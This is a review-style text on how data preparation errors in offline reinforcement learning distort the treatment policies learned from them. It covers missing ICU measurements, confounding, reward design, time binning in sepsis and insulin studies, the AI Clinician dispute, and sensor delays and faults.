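Fleming and colleagues found a similar pattern in 8,983 intensive care patients who received heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients with fewer tests were more stable. The researchers compared readings of aPTT, a measure of clotting time that doctors use to monitor heparin, just before and just after each observation. The median difference was 27.1 seconds when doctors had not ordered another clotting test, the prothrombin time, and 35.4 seconds when they had. Five other tests showed the same pattern, including three that doctors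 use to check for liver damage.

The AI Clinician's developers filled gaps in the patient records in two steps. They first carried the last measurement forward for a limited time that depended on the variable. They then estimated the remaining missing values from similar records (nearest-neighbour imputation), because their algorithm for forming patient states could not accept gaps.

The invented example below shows what happens to readings of lactate, whose level in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen. Staff measure it only in the first and last windows.

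| Window | True lactate | Measured | Carried forward | Straight line between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 3.5 | – | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 16:00–20:00 | 5.0 | – | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 20:00–24:00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If a doctor starts a vasopressor at 18:00 because the patient looks worse, the carried-forward data still list the earlier lactate of 2.0 at that time. The recorded lactate then triples after the drug is given, so the drug appears to have caused the decline that led the doctor to start it.

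The straight line is closer to the truth here, but its value for 12:00–16:00 depends on a measurement that staff took hours later. A policy trained on such values relies on information it will not have at the bedside. *TECM* (2025), which studies heparin treatment in surgical patients with sepsis, both carries measurements forward and uses straight-line interpolation.

Nearest-neighbour imputation fails in a different case, when doctors choose whom to test for reasons the database doesn't record. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded vital signs, and doctors measure lactate only in the 20 who look worst, finding an average of 4. The other 80 have a true average of 1.5, but the method gives them values near 4 because their only neighbours with a measurement are the sicker patients. The method works well when the recorded variables explain who gets tested.

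Later pipelines have changed the second step more than the first. *ClinSDT* carries values forward and then inserts the population median. *mimic sepsis* is Subramanian and Killian's corrected public version of the AI Clinician's cohort code. They replaced the original imputation with a new nearest-neighbour step because others could not reproduce the original. Sun and Tang's sepsis cohorts follow this code. Zhang, Liang and colleagues carry values forward and then use multiple imputation, which predicts each missing variable from the others. They checked the result by comparing each variable's distribution before and after imputation. Similar distributions are weak evidence that the filled-in values are right, because correct values would change the distribution if untested patients were healthier than tested ones.

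Fleming and colleagues propose adding a yes-or-no flag to the state for each variable, showing whether its value was originally missing. In their heparin data, the flags raised the estimated value of the learned policy under all four estimation methods they tried, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The flags also reflect local testing habits. A missing result means something different in a hospital that tests every patient every morning than in one that tests only when a doctor is worried.

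### Few records behind each recommendation

After filling the gaps, Komorowski and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the windows into 750 groups of similar records and treated each group as one patient state. They then counted how often each action led from one state to another.

Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how much data each count was based on. The training set had 13,666 admissions, and trajectories averaged 14.4 windows, which gives about 197,000 transitions, or an average of 260 per state and ten per combination of state and action. To limit the policy to familiar treatments, the developers discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Even so, their 2019 reply shows that in 237 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action no more than about 5% of the time. In a state of average size, 5% is 13 records, so a few mislabelled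 doses or wrong outcomes could change the recommendation.

### Rewards that stand in for health

When the reward is based on survival, it depends on when researchers check whether the patient is alive. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% had died by day 90. For about 1,300 admissions, the reward is therefore 100 if survival is measured at discharge and −100 if it is measured at day 90. The developers preferred 90-day survival, but the eRI data did not include it, so they tested the policy on hospital deaths, which meant that patients who died soon after going home counted as successes.

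The reward also comes long after the decisions. The AI Clinician's data end 48 hours after onset, but a complication in week 6 can still determine the reward for a dose on day 1. Lee and colleagues stop their trajectories at day 8 and reward survival to discharge, but at least 24% of the stays lasted 10 days or more.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) objects that the system's reward, based only on survival, ignores short-term goals. Fluids and vasopressors treat low blood pressure within minutes or hours, and the paper argues that the policy cannot learn when a patient needs them without a reward for better blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve short-term measures, including blood pressure and urine output, have sometimes worsened long-term survival in trials.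 Both points have merit, because a reward that comes long after treatment is noisy, while one based on short-term measures can favour good readings over good outcomes.

Several newer pipelines use intermediate rewards. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives its reward from clinicians' notes and reports an association between outcome-based rewards and more aggressive treatment. The comparison is observational, so it cannot show which reward would save more patients.

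| Pipeline | Reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | 100 for survival, −100 for death | Later events determine the reward for early doses |
| *ClinSDT* | Fall in SAPS-II, a severity score, from one window to the next | A value carried forward can hide a change in the score |
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues | 1 for survival, −1 for death, plus small amounts for changes in SOFA and high blood sugar | The reward omits some steroid harms, such as new infections |
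| *Learning Preference-Based Objectives* | Learned from clinical notes | Notes can repeat the clinicians' own misjudgements |

Readers can also use a reward definition to check the reported results. In Zhang, Liang and colleagues' training database, 38.6% of patients died, so the survival part of the reward averages about 0.23. The intermediate rewards add at most 0.15 a day for seven days, so the average total could be at most about 1.28. But the paper reports an estimated value of 1.84 for the clinicians' policy. Either the estimate is much too high or the calculation used a different scale from the one described.

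Severity scores are also a problem because a patient who dies has no final score. Consider two treatments, each given to 100 similar patients. With the first, everyone survives and the average final SOFA score is 8. With the second, the 20 sickest patients, who would have scored 14, die, and the others score the same. The average among survivors is now 6.5, so the treatment with 20 deaths looks better. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) addresses this problem using the AI Clinician's sepsis data. It records death separately from censoring, where a patient's later condition is unknown because they left hospital or the database lacks the information.

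### Confounding by severity

Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If the recorded state does not capture how sick they are, the treatment appears to cause the deaths. Statisticians call this confounding. In the invented example below, 2,000 patients share the same recorded state, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are severely ill. A vasopressor lowers mortality among both the severely ill and the rest.

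| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

A learning algorithm has access only to the last row. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the average reward is 27 for treated patients and 72 for untreated patients, so the learned policy withholds the drug. But treating everyone would lead to 22.5% mortality and an average reward of 55, while treating nobody would lead to 30% mortality and an average reward of 40.

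Conservative Q-learning does not solve this, because it penalizes actions that are rare in the data, and both actions here are common. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, who use the method, acknowledge that it cannot remove confounding. A more detailed state helps if it includes what the doctors responded to. The AI Clinician's 48 variables include much of that information, but not how a patient looks.

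Confounding also weakens one of the AI Clinician's main results, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to its recommendations. As Jeter and colleagues point out, a patient who received much more fluid than recommended may have been sicker from the start. The developers also concede that the comparison averages doses over the stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as having received the recommended dose.

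The AI Clinician's policy would have had eRI patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in reality, and would have given them less fluid than their doctors did. The simplest form of confounding would have made the policy avoid vasopressors, and its developers cite the results as evidence against a bias towards withholding treatment. The results do not rule out confounding, which can affect vasopressors and fluids differently.

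Randomized trials avoid the problem because they assign treatments at random. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial in emergency departments that compared earlier vasopressors and less fluid with more liberal use of fluid, and mortality was similar in the two groups. The trial did not test the AI Clinician's individual doses, but it does not support the idea that the system's general strategy would save many lives.

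### Treatment withdrawal near the end of life

When doctors and families decide to stop life-sustaining treatment, staff reduce the vasopressors even though the patient is getting worse. In the data, this looks like an ordinary dosing decision. Komorowski and colleagues excluded such patients because the doctors were no longer trying to maximize survival. The data had no direct label for these cases, so they removed patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the data period and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule misses patients who never received vasopressors or who died later. It may also remove some patients who were taken off the drug because they seemed to be recovering, but then died.

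In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (American Medical Informatics Association Annual Symposium, 2026), Ren and Liao tested whether policies copy this pattern. They trained two models on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates clinicians' doses and receives the patient's earlier doses as input. HCT-RL does not receive them, and combines imitation with conservative Q-learning.

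In their main test, Ren and Liao set every lactate value in the test patients' records to the same number and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, and measured the average strength of the recommended treatment, fluid and vasopressor combined. Guidelines recommend more treatment as lactate rises. The strength of HCT-RL's recommendations rose by about 10%, while that of MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels and partly recovered at extremely high levels.

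MedDT had scored better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated policy value was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4). A model that closely imitates clinicians scores well on these measures even when some of the behaviour it imitates is the withdrawal of care.

In another test, Ren and Liao lowered the blood pressure values in the patients' data, either alone or together with a rising heart rate and lactate. The second case is more dangerous and calls for a stronger response. But on MIMIC-IV data, which neither model had seen in training, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for it than for the first.

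Ren and Liao attribute these results to end-of-life care, which is plausible but unproven. Their data do not label the goals of care, so they could not remove patients receiving end-of-life care and check whether the effect disappeared. The two models also differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Changing lactate alone may create patients unlike any real ones, such as one with extreme lactate and otherwise normal readings.

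As part of its remedy, HCT-RL gives more weight to records whose actions are less common in similar situations, with weights limited to between 0.1 and 10 before rescaling. This reduces the influence of routine withdrawal, but it also increases the influence of rare actions, including those that exist only because of a typing error. Ye and colleagues' method for corrupted data instead gives less weight to records that resemble few others.

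### The dispute over cohorts and excluded hospitals

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's developers had chosen the wrong patients. Nearly two-thirds of the cohort never received a vasopressor, so in their view those patients didn't need the system's advice. In most of the developers' own models, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. The critics attributed this partly to the many healthier patients and partly to the evaluation method. In their own reproduction attempt, they used one-hour windows and selected 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Mortality in this group was 40%.

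The developers replied that deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest decisions in medicine, and that a dataset must include untreated patients to inform it. They also rejected the assumption that patients who received no vasopressor did not need one. Their argument is stronger on this point, because selecting patients by the treatment they eventually receive leaves out everyone who did well without it. The steroid cohort of 2026 has the same flaw. But a broad cohort makes it more important to measure severity well, because it mixes patients whom doctors treated very differently for good reasons.

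Jeter and colleagues also showed the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment. The policy's developers objected that one patient proves little and that they had not built the model Jeter and colleagues tested. They added that the doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggested an outside reason, and that the patient perhaps should have been excluded from the training data. If so, the case illustrates how easily a patient with special circumstances can remain in a cohort.

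The second argument concerned eRI. Jeter and colleagues noted that the developers had removed 1.66 million patients, 49% of the database, for missing data, and that only 2.3% remained in the final analysis. They doubted the quality of the remaining data because six dose records a day could all fall within one four-hour window, leaving the other 20 hours empty. They also calculated that 83.5% of the patients had sepsis, a figure they called absurd and attributed to biased exclusions.

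The developers replied that eRI is typical of real medical data, large but messy, and that they had excluded any hospital whose data were in doubt. Hospitals differ in what their computer systems transmit, and some lacked the staff to set up a connection for drug orders. The developers saw no reason these differences should change how an individual patient responds to fluids. They said the 83.5% figure left out more than 900,000 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no culture taken. Including them lowers the sepsis rate to about 10.4%.

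The correction also matters for the 2.3% figure, since most intensive care patients do not have sepsis and were not eligible for the analysis. Of the eligible sepsis patients in the hospitals that passed the quality check, 73.6% remained. Excluding whole hospitals for poor recording is also safer than keeping them, because a missing infusion record would otherwise count as "no drug given". However, the critics' point about six records a day still holds, because the threshold is an average for a hospital over a year and does not guarantee a usable record for any particular patient. Since the developers used eRI only for testing, errors in it would weaken the evidence for the policy but not change the policy.

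The two sides also disagreed about reproducibility. Jeter and colleagues asked for the code in October 2018 and received a link in February 2019. They doubted that anyone could rebuild the exact cohort without more guidance on missing values and the selection of infusions. The developers answered that a different cohort and a different model could not show whether their results were reproducible. Subramanian and Killian's later work supports the critics' concern about data preparation. They report numerous bug fixes to the original cohort code and warn that the size of the cohort depends on the version of MIMIC-III. They do not estimate how much the bugs affected the AI Clinician's recommendations.

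## How much harm does wrong timing in clinical data do?

Most researchers who train policies on hospital records first group the records into fixed time windows, a step known as temporal binning, because standard algorithms need a regular series of states and actions. Binning discards the order of events within each window, so even correct chart entries can form transitions that misrepresent what doctors saw and what their treatment did.

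### A drop in blood pressure inside a four-hour window

An invented patient has a mean arterial pressure of 76 mmHg at 08:00. At 08:10 it falls to 52, well below the usual target of 65, and at 08:20 a nurse starts a vasopressor. The pressure rises to 64 at 08:30 and to 78 at 09:00, where it stays until noon.

A window from 08:00 to 12:00 reduces this to an average blood pressure of 74 and a vasopressor dose. The low pressure lasted only 50 of the 240 minutes, so it barely affects the average, which makes it look as if a patient with normal pressure received a drug for low pressure.

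Most sepsis studies took their data format from the AI Clinician, which treats each four-hour interval as one step and draws both the state and the action from that interval. The state can then include information from after the decision, an error called look-ahead leakage. Here, most of the readings in the average of 74 came after the drug had worked, and a policy in use at 08:20 would not have them.

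Leakage also makes the recorded state depend on whether the treatment worked. If the drug had failed and the pressure had stayed at 52 until noon, the average would have been 53. The same decision at the same pressure therefore enters the data as a vasopressor given at 74 when the drug works and at 53 when it fails. If patients who respond are more likely to survive, a policy trained on these records can learn that vasopressors help patients with normal pressure and do little for those with low pressure.

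Frost and colleagues cite *Off by a beat* (2026), a paper on sepsis treatment by Tang, Yao and colleagues, as evidence that same-window pairing carries a significant risk of this bias. The recommended remedy is the shifted pairing that Sun and Tang use, where the state summarizes one window and the action comes from the next.

### Shifting the windows can reverse cause and effect

Shifting removes the leak, but it causes a different error when staff respond quickly. The table shows the transition in which the vasopressor starts, under four ways of preparing the same record. It assumes the pressure was 76 all morning before 08:00 and stayed at 78 after noon.

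| Preparation | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour windows, same-window pairing | 74 (08:00–12:00) | Vasopressor | 78 (12:00–16:00) |
| Four-hour windows, shifted | 76 (04:00–08:00) | Vasopressor | 74 (08:00–12:00) |
| One-hour windows, shifted | 76 (07:00–08:00) | Vasopressor | 62 (08:00–09:00) |
| Natural timing | 52 (08:20) | Vasopressor | 78 (09:00) |

In both shifted versions, the drop that prompted the treatment appears to be its result, which Frost and colleagues call causal inversion. The drug seems to lower the pressure by 14 points in the one-hour version, which makes that version look worse. But if the infusion continues, the next transition starts at 62, includes the vasopressor and ends at 78, close to what happened. One-hour windows therefore produce a misleading transition followed by a useful one, while the four-hour data contain no state with low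 pressure.

Frost and colleagues measured how often inversion occurs in the records of 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions. They looked for pairs of events where staff seemed to react to a glucose reading within four hours. In 39,342 pairs, a reading above 10.0 mmol/L preceded an increase in the insulin rate, and in 2,049 pairs, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L preceded a reduction or a stop. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

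Even with one-hour windows, more than 70% of all pairs fell within a single window, and the share rose with longer windows. Every such pair is inverted in shifted data.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If readings come at random times, a response 14 minutes later falls in the next one-hour window only when the reading comes in the last 14 minutes of its own window, which happens 23% of the time. The other 77% of pairs share a window, and with four-hour windows 94% do. Shifting is therefore least reliable for fast responses, which emergencies usually require. Some of the pairs may not be reactions, since an insulin change three hours after a reading could have another cause.

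The same analysis also found that averaging hid many episodes of high and low glucose. For example, readings of 3.0 and 9.0 in one window average 6.0, which is normal, although the patient had dangerously low blood sugar. Windows also merged separate insulin adjustments into one action, so an increase followed by a cut can look like no change.

These findings apply to much of the field. Of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals of ten minutes to six months, and 16 used only four-hour windows. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and one modelled the irregular timing.

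### A simulated trial of binned data

To measure how much distortions in the data harm a policy, Frost and colleagues trained policies on differently prepared versions of the same data and ran them in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. They used 18 of the 30 virtual patients for training, six to decide when to stop training and six for the final test. Each simulated run lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL (the target range was 70 to 180).

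The simulated clinician could change the insulin rate only at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers prepared its decisions in three ways:

- The unprocessed data kept the real gaps between decisions.
- The interpolated data treated every ten minutes as a new decision, so a rate held for an hour became six decisions.
- The binned data averaged observations and actions over two or four hours, with observations taken from the window before the action to avoid look-ahead leakage.

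They then trained behavioural cloning, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) on each version, with 50 training runs per combination. The table compares the resulting policies with the simulated clinician. Its last column concerns CQL and IQL.

| Training data | Performance in the simulator | Retrospective estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | CQL and IQL much better than the clinician | Reasonably accurate |
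| Interpolated, 10 minutes | Only IQL better, by a modest amount | Reasonably accurate |
| Binned, two hours | No method better | Far too high |
| Binned, four hours | All methods worse | Far too high |

Policies trained on four-hour windows scored up to 60% lower than those trained on unprocessed data. The score runs from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result observed, so this is a loss of measured performance, not a 60% rise in harm to patients. On the clinical measures, only unprocessed data led to consistent improvements in both time in the target range and the share of runs that ended early. Cloned policies trained on binned data did especially badly, with nearly all their runs ending early.

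The interpolated data contain no averages or inverted pairs, yet most policies trained on them did not beat the clinician either. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies learn to act as if they can make a new decision every ten minutes. Such a policy might set a high insulin rate as if it could soon lower it, but the rate may then run for two hours. However, the policies also did worse than expected in a version of the simulator that allowed a decision every ten minutes. The researchers suspect that splitting one long action into many short ones gives errors more chances to build up.

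A similar mismatch may explain part of the loss from binning. In both versions of the simulator, policies acted either every ten minutes or at random gaps of up to two hours. A policy trained on four-hour windows never ran at four-hour intervals, so the experiment does not distinguish harm caused by false transitions from harm caused by acting at an unfamiliar pace. Four hours is also long for this setting, because the simulated clinician decided every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged between three and four decisions.

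Binning also had little chance to help in the simulator. Hospital researchers often bin data to cope with irregular and missing measurements, but the simulator measured glucose every ten minutes without fail. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that simple observations and random decision times may have made their policies more sensitive to binning than policies in real care would be. But the gaps between real decisions reflect the patient's condition, and binning would discard that information.

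The trial covered only methods that learn directly from transitions, whereas the AI Clinician relied on counts of moves between patient states. The AI Clinician's data have the same timing problems, but the 60% figure does not measure how those problems affected its recommendations. The simulated results are strong evidence that binning can do serious harm, but they reveal little about how much it has done in any particular sepsis study.

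### Retrospective tests can miss the damage

Frost and colleagues also estimated each policy's performance from recorded data alone, as most medical studies do. For policies trained on binned data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the results in the simulator. The estimation method trains a second Q-function on the same prepared data. If inverted or averaged transitions make a harmful dose look beneficial, both the policy and its evaluation contain that error.

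More records would not necessarily correct such an estimate. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse what happens when a summary merges patient histories that differ in ways that matter. Their theory covers a single decision. In an invented example of the problem, two equally large groups of patients both have an average pressure of 74 in the window before a treatment decision. The pressure dipped and recovered in one group and was steady in the other. Doctors treat half of each group at random. The table gives survival with and without treatment under two assumptions about the drug.

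| Group | Drug helps after a dip | Drug helps when pressure is steady |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure dipped | 100% treated, 60% untreated | 60% treated, 100% untreated |
| Pressure steady | 60% treated, 100% untreated | 100% treated, 60% untreated |
| Both groups combined | 80% treated, 80% untreated | 80% treated, 80% untreated |

A policy that treats only patients whose pressure dipped would save everyone under the first assumption and 60% under the second. The binned data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which value is right.

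The general condition uses a ratio for each action, which is the probability that the new policy chooses it divided by the probability that the clinicians chose it. The data are guaranteed to identify the policy's value only if this ratio is the same for all the histories merged into one record. Even a policy that uses only the average pressure can fail this condition. If clinicians treated patients more often after a dip, the ratio differs between patients who had a dip and those who didn't, even though the new policy treats both groups alike.

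### Keeping the natural intervals

Semi-Markov models avoid binning by leaving each decision at its real time. Each transition gains a fifth element, Δt, which is the number of time steps until the next decision. The target for the Q-value becomes

r + γ^Δt · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the sum of the rewards received during the gap, with later ones discounted. Suppose an insulin rate earns a reward of 1 every ten minutes, γ is 0.99 per ten-minute step and the best action in the next state is worth 50. If the rate lasts 30 minutes, the discounted rewards add up to 2.97 and the next state contributes 0.99³ × 50 = 48.5, totaling 51.5. If it lasts two hours, the two parts are 11.4 and 44.3, totaling 55.7. A standard update would multiply the 50 by 0.99 in both cases, as if the gaps were equally long.

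*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to make this change in nearly any offline method that learns Q-values. In a small grid world where moves took different amounts of time, three standard algorithms learned a worse route, while their semi-Markov versions found the best one.

They then applied the approach to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using records of 28,444 patients from four randomized trials. Doctors adjust the dose according to the INR, a measure of clotting time that should stay between 2 and 3. Clinic visits were one day to three months apart, and 23 days apart on average. Weekly windows would have merged the frequent early visits, so the researchers also built a version with daily steps for comparison.

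The policy trained on daily steps mostly recommended keeping the dose unchanged. With an average gap of 23 days between visits, one real decision becomes 23 rows, and 22 of them record the dose as maintained. The daily version also interpolated the INR linearly between visits, so its states contained information from future visits. The semi-Markov policy changed doses in roughly the same directions as the clinicians, with a slight bias towards increases. This behaviour is more plausible, but it does not show that patients would do better. Adding the elapsed time to the state of a standard model did not work either, because training hardly converged.

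A semi-Markov model still needs the rewards between decisions. Fatemi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each day in the target range and used straight lines to estimate the INR on days without a measurement. If the INR is 1.6 at one visit and 3.2 at another 20 days later, the line lies between 2 and 3 from day 5 to day 17, which gives 13 rewards. The reward can use the later measurement because it evaluates a decision after the fact, whereas a state must contain only what was known at the time. The estimate depends on the assumption that the INR changes steadily between visits. That assumption has support in the medical literature for INR, but it would be unsafe for blood pressure in intensive care.

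The gaps in the data also depend on how often staff reassessed patients. If a new hospital checks its patients half as often, each dose will go unchanged for longer than it did in training, and the learned values may be wrong. Researchers must also decide what counts as a decision when staff check a patient and change nothing, as Frost and Harris had to for insulin. The method remains rare, and the only study in Frost and colleagues' review that modelled irregular timing was a later warfarin study by several members of the same team.

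### Do shorter windows help?

Researchers who keep binning could at least use shorter windows. According to Sun and Tang, a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues found that one-hour steps significantly changed the learned sepsis policy. To test the effect under controlled conditions, Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, 5.9% of which ended in death.

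Their training method, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions that clinicians were reasonably likely to take. They ran it in two versions, one with a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour based on similar patients and one with a neural network. To compare policies fairly, they tested each on data at all four step sizes. When they tested a four-hour policy on one-hour data, it repeated each action for four steps. When they tested a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they took its action at the start of each four-hour window and repeated it to the end.

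The table gives results for the version with the fixed estimate. Survival earns 100 points and the test applies no discount, so the values can be read as estimated survival percentages. The clinicians' value is 94.1. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patient stays behind an estimate.

| Training step | Value on one-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
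|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence is modest. All the intervals overlap, and on one-hour data the four-hour policy has the highest estimate, although its sample size is below the researchers' minimum of 40. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but the one-hour comparison effectively relies on 50 or fewer. With the neural network, the pattern across step sizes differed, and more estimates fell below the clinicians' value (12 of 32, compared with 7 of 32).

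Every version used the shifted pairing, so the study did not measure look-ahead leakage. The test data also had fixed windows, and Frost and colleagues found retrospective estimates unreliable on such data. On four-hour data, a one-hour policy could not respond to anything that happened within a window, so it lost the main advantage it should have had. The near-identical values in the four-hour column therefore do not show that step size is unimportant.

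Very short windows would reduce causal inversion by separating most triggers from their responses. With ten-minute windows, a glucose reading and an insulin change 14 minutes later always fall in different windows. But the results from interpolated data suggest that a policy trained on ten-minute steps may fail because real decisions are made less often.

### The case for four hours

Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, defended its four-hour windows in their reply to Jeter and colleagues. They conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" but called it an initial compromise between data availability and the ability to model sudden changes. They said later versions might use shorter intervals or a different approach.

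The AI Clinician's developers also questioned whether a faster system would address the right problem. Jeter and colleagues had suggested giving fluids or vasopressors in direct response to falling blood pressure. The developers argued that such a system may restore blood pressure but would only reproduce what clinicians have tried for decades under treatment guidelines. They meant the AI Clinician to address open questions, such as which patients need vasopressors, when to start them and how to balance them against fluids.

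This is a fair reason to study long-term strategy, but it does not remove the timing problem. Clinicians must still decide when to start a vasopressor, and four-hour windows can hide the drop in blood pressure that prompted the decision. Limited data also justifies long windows better for some variables than for others. Staff recorded fluids and vasopressors about once an hour in MIMIC-III, so doses did not require such long windows. Laboratory results are scarcer, but newer neural networks can process irregular measurements directly, so researchers no longer need to group doses into four-hour windows because test results are sparse.

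## What goes wrong in data from sensors, vehicles and machines?

Sensors take readings at regular intervals, so irregular timing is less of a problem in machine data than in hospital records. But most sensors measure their target indirectly, and software alters each reading several times before it becomes part of a transition. A fault in a sensor or its software can produce the same error in thousands of transitions.

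### From sensor signals to transitions

Suppose a car is following another vehicle. Its camera takes 30 images per second, its radar takes 20 readings and its wheel sensors take 100. Engineers turn these signals into transitions in five steps:

1. They sample every signal at a common time step, such as a tenth of a second. Shorter events can disappear.
2. They synchronise the clocks. If the camera's clock is wrong by 50 milliseconds and the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing at 20 metres per second, the camera and radar disagree about the gap by one metre.
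3. They filter out random jumps, often by averaging recent readings. An average of the last five readings, taken a tenth of a second apart, describes the situation 0.2 seconds ago.
4. They estimate the state, including quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the other vehicle's acceleration.
5. They compute the reward from the estimated state, so an error in the gap also changes the penalty for following too closely.

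Driving researchers can rarely skip the last step, because most available datasets lack meaningful reward labels (*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, 2025).

A simple model covers the most common measurement errors:

y(t) = x(t − d) + b + e(t)

Here y(t) is the reading at time t, x is the true value, d is the delay, b is the bias and e(t) is random noise that averages zero. The delay causes no error while x is constant, but the error grows as x changes faster. If x rises at a steady rate v, the delay makes the reading too low by v × d, and if x falls at that rate, it makes the reading too high by the same amount.

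### A glucose monitor that lags by ten minutes

Wearable glucose monitors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin, which follows blood glucose with a delay. If the delay is 10 minutes and blood glucose has been falling by 2 mg/dL per minute for some time, a monitor with no bias or noise reads 2 × 10 = 20 mg/dL too high.

| Time | Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Monitor reading (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
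| 08:00 | 120 | 140 |
| 08:10 | 100 | 120 |
| 08:25 | 70 | 90 |
| 08:35 | 50 | 70 |

If the threshold for low glucose is 70, the monitor's reading reaches it ten minutes late, when the true value is already 50. A policy that receives only the current reading may keep delivering insulin during those ten minutes. If the reward is also calculated from the monitor's readings, training counts that time as spent in the safe range. Comparing the average reading with the average from blood samples may not reveal the problem, because the monitor reads too high while glucose falls and too low while it rises, and these errors can cancel out.

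A policy can partly compensate for the delay if its state includes earlier readings. In the training data, worse outcomes may have followed a reading of 90 after a steep fall than a steady 90. But the policy learns to correct for the specific delay in that data. Suppose it learned from a monitor with a 10-minute delay and now runs on one with a 2-minute delay. If glucose is falling by 2 points a minute, a true value of 70 appears as 74. The policy would respond as if the true value were about 54 and might cut the insulin too sharply.

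Such a change is realistic, because reported delays vary. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* says the body's part of the delay is generally 5 to 15 minutes. *Myths and methodologies*, a review of methods for measuring glucose control, reports an average of 5 to 6 minutes in healthy adults and about 2 minutes for newer models. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring into the future* estimates 8 to 10 minutes when glucose is stable, but cites reports of up to 45 minutes. Part of the delay comes from the device, including the software that smooths its signal, so a software update could change the delay.

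*A Comparison of the Interstitial and Blood Glucose Responses*, a randomised trial of sugary drinks, found that the glucose sensor was less accurate when glucose was falling and when it was low, which is when too much insulin is most dangerous. The trial measured the sensor's error but did not train a dosing policy, so it does not show how much harm a learned policy would do.

### Common faults and what they teach a policy

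The examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | What the log contains | What a policy may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A pressure sensor reads slightly higher every month | Normal pressure is too high |
| Stuck value | A speed sensor repeats 12 metres per second while the car brakes | Braking does not slow the car |
| Dropout | Software stores a lost radar reading as an empty road | Accelerating towards a hidden vehicle is safe |
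| Saturation | A flow meter reads its maximum of 100 when the flow is 150 | Opening the valve further has no effect |
| Delay | Camera images arrive 0.3 seconds late | The vehicle ahead is farther away than it is |
| Mismatched clocks | Brake records run half a second behind position records | The car slows down before anyone brakes |
| Action not carried out | The log contains a command for full thrust, but a blocked thruster delivers half | Full thrust is weak |

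*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, simulates several sensor faults. Its dropout fault sets readings to zero at random. Another fault shuffles a sensor's values across time to imitate crossed signals. Each shuffled value remains plausible on its own but no longer fits the other readings taken at the same moment.

The last fault in the table needs a model of its own, because it concerns the action. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) studies a floating robot with eight thrusters and describes their faults with one formula:

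applied thrust = s × commanded thrust + δ

A faulty thruster may deliver only a fraction of the commanded thrust, deliver none, or stick open and add a constant thrust. Suppose a thruster delivers half the commanded thrust. On a scale from 0 to 1, a command of 0.8 then produces a thrust of 0.4. If the log contains the command, training attributes the effect of 0.4 to an action of 0.8. After a repair, the learned policy would use twice the thrust it needs.

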